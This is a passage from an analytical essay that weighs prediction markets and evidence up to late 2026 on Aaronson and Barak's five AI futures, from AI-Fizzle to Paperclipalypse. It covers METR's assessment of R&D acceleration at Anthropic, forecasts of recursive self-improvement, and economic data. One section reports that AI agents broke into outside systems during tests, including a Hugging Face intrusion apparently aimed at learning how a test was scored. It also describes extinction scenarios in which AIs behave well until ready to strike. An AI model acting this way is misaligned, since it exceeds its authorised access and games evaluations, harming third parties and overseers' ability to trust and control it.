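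On the other Manifold market, one trader made a single purchase of 2,000 mana, about a fifth of everything traded there by December 2025. The Metaculus odds moved much less. No world's probability changed by more than 1.8 percentage points as the number of forecasters grew from 220 to 230.

In a busy market, traders would soon correct a wrong price because they could profit from it. They have almost no reason to do so when the payoff comes in 2150. At 5% a year, money grows by a factor of about 424 (1.05¹²⁴) between 2026 and 2150, so 100 mana in 2150 is worth about a quarter of one mana today.

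This makes even a very low price unattractive. A trader on *Which AI future will we get?* complained that 1.2% was far too low for AI-Fizzle, because nobody should be that sure a technology won't arrive a couple of decades late. If he had been certain that AI would fizzle and could buy at just 0.7%, he would pay 0.7 mana and receive 100 in 2150. If he could earn 5% a year elsewhere, the same 0.7 mana would grow to almost 300 by then.

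The two Manifold markets give an even clearer example. In spring 2025 Paperclipalypse stood at 7% on one and 30% on the other. Had both prices been available at once, a trader could have bet on extinction for 7 mana in the first market and against it for 70 in the second. If both markets were settled the same way and paid out, one of the bets would return 100 mana whatever happened, a profit of 23 on an outlay of 77. Spread over 125 years, that is about 0.2% a year. One trader noticed that the markets were duplicates and mentioned it "if anyone cares about arbitrage in 120 years".

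When someone asked what the point of betting was, another trader answered that you might expect the perceived probability to rise, which would let you sell at a profit long before 2150. People who trade for this reason are predicting what other traders will think in a few months or years, which they can do well without knowing anything about the 22nd century.

### Who would collect, and who would decide?

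Nobody would be alive to collect on a bet on Paperclipalypse, either. Someone who cares only about winning mana should therefore never bet on extinction, however likely he thinks it is. This may partly explain why its probability was only 7% in the first Manifold market.

Metaculus users have a similar reason to leave extinction out, because they get a final score only if someone survives to calculate it. A forecaster who agreed exactly with the July 2025 odds would maximize his expected score by moving the 16.5% on Paperclipalypse to the other four worlds in proportion, which would raise Futurama from 27% to 32%. Since Paperclipalypse still had 16.5%, many forecasters were presumably giving their honest opinion and ignoring the score. That makes the figure more useful as a survey, but not as evidence that accurate forecasters expect extinction.

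Barak's joke also applies to Singularia, where people may well have lost interest in Metaculus. The forecasters' odds implied a more than one-in-three chance that civilization would not recognizably continue.

If people survive to resolve these questions, they will have to rely on opinion. The first Manifold market leaves the decision to whoever moderates the site in 2150. Its creator suspected that Metaculus's date of 2050 was too early for a correct answer, but admitted that both dates were too far off for people to bet for profit. The creator of *Which AI future will we get?* will try to settle the question himself, using the market's odds as a guide unless he thinks they are mistaken or manipulated. This is somewhat circular, because traders who expect Futurama to have the highest odds at the end have a reason to buy it now, whatever they think of AI.

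A judge might also not be free to answer honestly. One trader predicted that in an AI-Dystopia the market would "be forced to resolve as singularia", the world in which AIs are like benevolent gods. A government that used AI to watch everyone might insist that its citizens lived in that world.

Even a free and honest judge would have trouble with some cases. A trader asked what would happen if there were several godlike AIs and only some were benevolent. Aaronson's vision for 2050 avoids this problem because its single AI allows no rivals, but the market has no such rule. Another question was whether a world war that stopped AI research would count as AI-Fizzle. It would under the market's short definition, in which AI "doesn't have a huge impact". But if countries had fought the war over AI, a judge could reasonably decide that AI had done great harm and choose AI-Dystopia.

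Harm can also have several causes. One trader expected AI to concentrate power among the wealthy, but doubted that anyone could separate AI's effect from that of automation in general. In the comments on the original post, a reader cited the economist Dean Baker's related argument that if AI leads to more inequality, the cause will be rules that governments can change, such as patents and copyrights, and not AI itself. Two judges could therefore agree that society had become much more unequal since 2023 but disagree about whether AI was the cause.

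*Which AI future will we get?* has one sensible rule for disputed cases, which lets its creator divide the payout. If he thought a future was 60% Futurama and 40% AI-Dystopia, he could pay 60 mana per Futurama share and 40 per AI-Dystopia share. This fits Aaronson and Barak's point that the same future can be both. But the odds are still hard to interpret, because a price of 36% for Futurama might mean a 36% chance of a clear Futurama or a larger chance of a partial one.

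### Five boxes

The number of categories also affects the odds. People tend to give a possibility more probability when it is divided into many subcategories and the alternative is left whole, a known bias noted on the page of a related Manifold market about how artificial general intelligence might have an "okay" outcome. Aaronson and Barak's flowchart leaves AI-Fizzle whole and divides its alternative into four. Someone with no opinion who spread the odds evenly would give AI a 20% chance of fizzling, but 50% if the only question were whether AI would fizzle.

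The same would happen if Paperclipalypse were split into The Void and Codeville, as Mowshowitz proposed. With six worlds, even odds would put human extinction at 33% instead of 20%. People who have thought hard about AI will be less suggestible than this, but the Metaculus figures are nearly even, which gives some reason to suspect that the number of categories influenced the forecasts.

One trader thought the most likely result was that the prediction market *Which AI future will we get?* would never be settled. He argued that there would be no "AI future", only constant improvements in many kinds of models, and that nobody would be able to identify when the singularity started. People have kept trading, and the market was still open in June 2026, with 117 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator* listing.

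The listing also includes a narrower question by the same creator, whether an AI winter will happen by 2030. Traders put the chance at 25%. An AI winter differs from AI-Fizzle because progress could resume afterwards, and the creator will still have to decide what counts as a winter. But he can do so in a few years, which gives traders a reason to correct a bad price. Someone sure that no winter is coming could pay 75 mana and collect 100 about four years later, a return of roughly 7.5% a year.

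## Which worlds does the evidence up to 2026 favour?

Aaronson and Barak mention many developments that people could notice long before 2050, such as steeply rising costs, AI proofs of hard theorems, job losses and AI that improves itself. By early December 2026 there was evidence on most of these, although much of it came from AI companies.

### Has AI run out of steam?

Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They studied internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true rate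 were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many standard tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later gains, or that Anthropic might tune its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

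All of these estimates are above 1, so none indicates that progress has stalled, and they differ only in how much it has sped up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump when Mythos appeared, but even an unchanged pace would be steady progress.

Aaronson suggested in 2023 that AI might fizzle because companies were running out of training data. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in data, algorithms or computing power that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the assessment. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted the analysis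 of bottlenecks along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

The evidence on costs is mixed. METR was confident that Anthropic's speedup did not come from increasing its training computation faster than before. If each gain were getting much more expensive, one would expect the opposite. But The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that US prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades. Heavy demand caused this increase, so it hardly suggests disappointment with AI, but it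 makes AI less attractive for tasks where it was barely worth using.

Customers are paying for AI. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 up to the time he wrote.

Part of that acceleration could come from the faster-growing company making up more of the total. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold. Suppose OpenAI starts with $3 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 5.1-fold in the first year and 6.7-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. Revenue also measures only what customers pay, and a company can increase it quickly by selling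 below cost.

Aaronson and Barak's technical explanation for a fizzle was about reliability as well as performance, and the evidence against AI-Fizzle is weaker on reliability. METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify and might therefore overstate the real improvement. An AI that succeeds at a hard task nine times out of ten may do very well on a test and still be useless for approving payments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study how well AI agents work in practice, include among their writings in *At a glance* a February 2026 paper on the gap between agents' capability and their reliability.

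AI probably did not stop improving soon after 2023. But it could keep improving on tests and still have a disappointing effect on most people's work.

### Theorems, tools and break-ins

Aaronson had also wondered whether AI would ever get beyond recombining ideas from the internet. In late November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mowshowitz also quoted Aaronson's reaction, "HOLY SHIT" repeated four times, to the recent run of AI proofs.

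The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A successful check shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. Until independent mathematicians have done this, the claim is best treated as unverified. The same applies to the two proofs of VP ≠ VNP that OpenAI and Anthropic published the same month.

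If even one of these proofs is correct, AI can prove hard theorems, as it does in Futurama. This is strong evidence against the kind of AI-Fizzle that Aaronson described, at least in mathematics. Developers can let a model attempt millions of proofs and train it on those the checker accepts, so they don't need more human writing. They have no similar checker for a company's strategy or a novel, where a shortage of human data may still matter.

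However, the proofs don't make Futurama more likely than the transformed worlds, because a superintelligence would prove hard theorems too. Whether AI remains a tool distinguishes them better. METR's interviewees said that Anthropic's researchers used their models mainly as assistants, and that AI rarely contributed anything entirely by itself. So far, this largely matches what Aaronson and Barak expected in Futurama.

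Aaronson and Barak also predicted that in Futurama only a few fringe thinkers would regard AI as sentient. That prediction has become a little less secure. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz discusses a paper from the Center for AI Safety that calls for designing AI systems so that nobody has grounds to claim rights for them. A safety organization would be unlikely to propose this if it expected only fringe thinkers to make such claims.

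Futurama also has accidents, but the vast majority result from human negligence or malice. The incidents of 2026 are harder to classify. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions several in which AI agents hacked outside systems. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing in July broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic's models breached three organizations during tests that people had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

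People were negligent in at least some of these cases, but negligence is only part of the explanation. The agents attacked without anyone asking them to, and that behaviour is dangerous no matter who is to blame for failing to contain it. Aaronson and Barak allow for such systems in Futurama, where developers keep them within an operating envelope. The incidents show that two leading companies had not yet managed to do this, even during their own tests.

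The misbehaviour of AI agents in 2026 also bears on Barak's disagreement with Yudkowsky. In the standard version of Paperclipalypse, AIs behave perfectly until they are ready to strike. People discovered the 2026 agents' misbehaviour, which fits Barak's expectation of visible accidents well before a catastrophe. It doesn't show that such accidents will always be visible, because other schemes may have gone unnoticed. The evidence is compatible with the early years of either Futurama or Paperclipalypse.

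### Who has gained so far?

The evidence on jobs and wealth is mostly indirect. The National Memo calculates that total US wages rose by 4.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but by only 0.6% after inflation. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% during the quarter. People paid for some of this from their savings, and richer households were probably spending gains from shares, whose prices had risen for several years, largely because of AI.

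Total wages are still rising slightly, so there have not been massive job losses across the economy. But particular groups could have suffered serious losses. If 2% of workers lost their jobs and everyone else got a real raise of 2.7%, total wages would rise by about 0.6%. The rise is also little reassurance about the future, because wages in Kulveit and colleagues' model rise before they collapse.

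The boom has also made some things harder for people outside it. The National Memo reports that construction workers have become scarce in parts of the country, and that investment in buildings other than data centers has fallen since the start of 2025. Interest rates on ten-year government bonds have risen by about one percentage point in a year. Most commentators blame AI spending, although The National Memo is not sure they are right. AI spending may therefore be making mortgages less affordable for families who own no AI shares.

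This resembles AI-Dystopia in who gains, but not in scale. A boom in share prices can enrich a small group for a few years and then end, as it would in AI-Fizzle. Owners who kept getting richer because they no longer needed workers would be better evidence of AI-Dystopia, but one year of slow wage growth does not show that.

The evidence is clearer that a few companies control the most capable systems. METR found that Anthropic had three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October. Anthropic's researchers therefore had better AI than anyone outside the company, and Anthropic decided what METR could publish about them. The company sold shares to the public in November, so more people can now profit from its success, but small shareholders have little say over an unreleased model.

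Surveillance is the hardest part of AI-Dystopia to check, because governments keep much of it secret. The nearest thing to new evidence is Mowshowitz's report in *AI #197* that US security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and that Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Anyone who could break today's encryption could read a great many private messages, but the call to upgrade does not show that anyone is already doing this.

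The machines in AI-Dystopia are obedient, but the break-ins are evidence that today's AI sometimes is not. A dictator would not want robot police that pursued their own goals. Better control over AI would make accidents like those of 2026 less likely, but it would also make AI more useful to him, so disobedience today is weak evidence about whether people will face AI-Dystopia later.

### AI that builds AI

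The transformed worlds depend on recursive self-improvement, and AI companies now publish figures meant to show how close they are to it. Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in AI self-improvement in November, according to The Random Archivist's personal blog post *2027*.

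Employees give much larger figures. In informal polls, those who used Anthropic's best internal model in October estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called these polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

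Even if the employees were right, the company would progress less than 12 times as fast. Suppose half the time needed to improve a model goes into work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half into waiting for training runs that AI cannot shorten. A project that used to take 12 months would then take 6.5 months (6 of waiting and 0.5 of work), which is about 1.8 times as fast.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the total pace is 1.9 times the old rate, AI would account for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would give a pace of 1.72 times the old rate. This result depends a lot on the estimate of the total pace.

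| Total pace compared with the old rate | Pace due to AI, if AI causes 80% of the increase |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative estimate) | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 2.44 |

Faster research is not enough for AI self-improvement to sustain itself, because each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months and every improvement makes research 1.5 times faster. If each also requires twice as much work as the one before, the next two take 16 and about 21 months, and progress slows down. If each requires only 1.2 times as much work, the next two take 9.6 and about 7.7 months. Each interval is then a fifth shorter than the last, so in this simple model an endless series of improvements would take five years in total.

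METR's figures show that AI already speeds up research at Anthropic, but not which of these two cases is closer to the truth. The loop still needs people. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. However, METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports an independent test in which AI agents worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. METR's assessment is more recent and covers stronger models, so agents might do better now. Still, the case studies suggest that agents have difficulty deciding what to try and what a result means, which an index of well-specified tasks would mostly not measure.

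AI is nowhere near providing its own hardware. People make the chips, build the data centers and supply the power. US investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). In this respect, 2026 looks less like Singularia than 2023 did, because AI companies now depend far more on human industry.

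Hardware may be the last thing to change, however. Tom Davidson, an AI forecasting researcher, has a simple model of a "software-only singularity", in which AIs improve themselves by writing better software for existing computers. The model predicts superintelligence in around a year in that case, so AI could far surpass people while they are still laying cables for new hardware.

### Two views of the next few years

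Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the best-known argument that civilization will recognizably continue. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they called even electricity and the internet "normal" technologies. They rejected treating AI as something like a separate species. Aaronson and Barak compare the AIs of Singularia and Paperclipalypse to a separate species, so in their typology Narayanan and Kapoor expect one of the worlds in which civilization recognizably continues.

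They reason that after an invention, companies have to turn it into products, workers have to change what they do, and lawmakers have to adapt the rules. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that he expects AI's effects over "decades, not months or years" because so many things have to go right. He also thought people could do a lot to shape those effects, which leaves open whether they get Futurama or AI-Dystopia. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, agreed that people were taking up generative AI in an entirely ordinary way.

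The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, takes nearly the opposite view. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. The group forecasts when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. At that point, a company would rather keep its AIs and dismiss all its human researchers than keep a team of the world's best researchers without the AIs. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance that such an AI would arrive before 2029.

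METR's report led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to change their minds within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they all expected an automated AI researcher in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed AI down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
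|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's full model, assuming AI now multiplies the pace by 1.7 | February 2027 |

Nearly all of these methods use information from the same company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The full model also takes the factor of 1.7 as a fact. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a factor that large by November. Suppose a study like METR's would find such a factor 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. Someone who started at 4% should then move to 25%, which is a big change but far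 from certainty. Lifland and colleagues did have other evidence, and they admitted that their hurried analysis might contain errors.

The record of *AI 2027*'s predictions also gives some reason for caution. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that progress on measures such as test results and revenue was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%. By November they thought that AI's contribution to research, meaning how much it speeds up its own development, was five months ahead of the scenario. These findings can both be right because they concern different kinds of progress.

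Not everyone who shares their general outlook accepts the new dates. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He pointed out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can produce very different dates.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar complaint about readers who became more sympathetic to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. They asked how reliable these readers' evidence could have been if a single product changed their minds about where AI was going. One could ask the same of forecasters who changed their minds because of a single report, although 11 weeks inside a company should count for more than a product launch.

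The two groups agree on more than one might expect. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but denied that any achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's report therefore makes such a discontinuity more likely but does not refute his main claim. A company could have a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 while hospitals, courts and builders went on working much as before, at least for a time.

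The disagreement is about how long AI would depend on people to adopt it. If AI mainly produces better AI, people still have to decide to use it, and the delays Narayanan describes apply. If it soon becomes able to start companies, run laboratories and direct robots on its own, it will not have to wait for people to adopt it. Neither the history of electricity nor an index of test scores can settle this, because electricity could not act on its own and the tests do not measure how the rest of the world responds.

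### Barak's yardstick

Barak suggested using changes in GDP to tell the kinds of worlds apart. The latest American figures are high. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that the government raised its estimate of annualised growth between July and September from 3.4% to 4.3%, and attributed the revision partly to stronger business investment in AI and software.

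These figures are still within the normal historical range. Growth was 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and only 0.2% at the end of 2025. Growth in the second and third quarters of 2026 averaged about 3.3%, close to the 3.1% average since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). Even if growth stayed at 4.3%, the economy would take over 16 years to double. Also, Barak's graph showed world GDP, which a boom in American data centers would raise by a smaller percentage.

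The large spending on AI adds rather little to growth because much of it goes to imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data center, including $70 million on imported chips, US GDP rises by only $30 million. The National Memo reports that the trade deficit was close to a record, mostly because of imported chips and similar equipment.

The part that does add to GDP is mainly the cost of building AI, not the benefit of using it. Building nuclear power stations also added to GDP, yet Aaronson and Barak chose nuclear power as their example of a technology that fizzled. Even if AI disappointed everyone in 2028, building data centers would still have raised growth in 2026. A better sign of Futurama or AI-Dystopia would be growth that stayed fast after construction slowed because other industries were producing more with the AI they already had.

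GDP does not yet favour the continuing worlds over AI-Fizzle. It shows that no economic transformation has begun, but it may be a late indicator of one. The Commerce Department publishes its first estimate about a month after each quarter ends, and a superhuman AI researcher might work inside a company for much longer than that before affecting anything the department counts.
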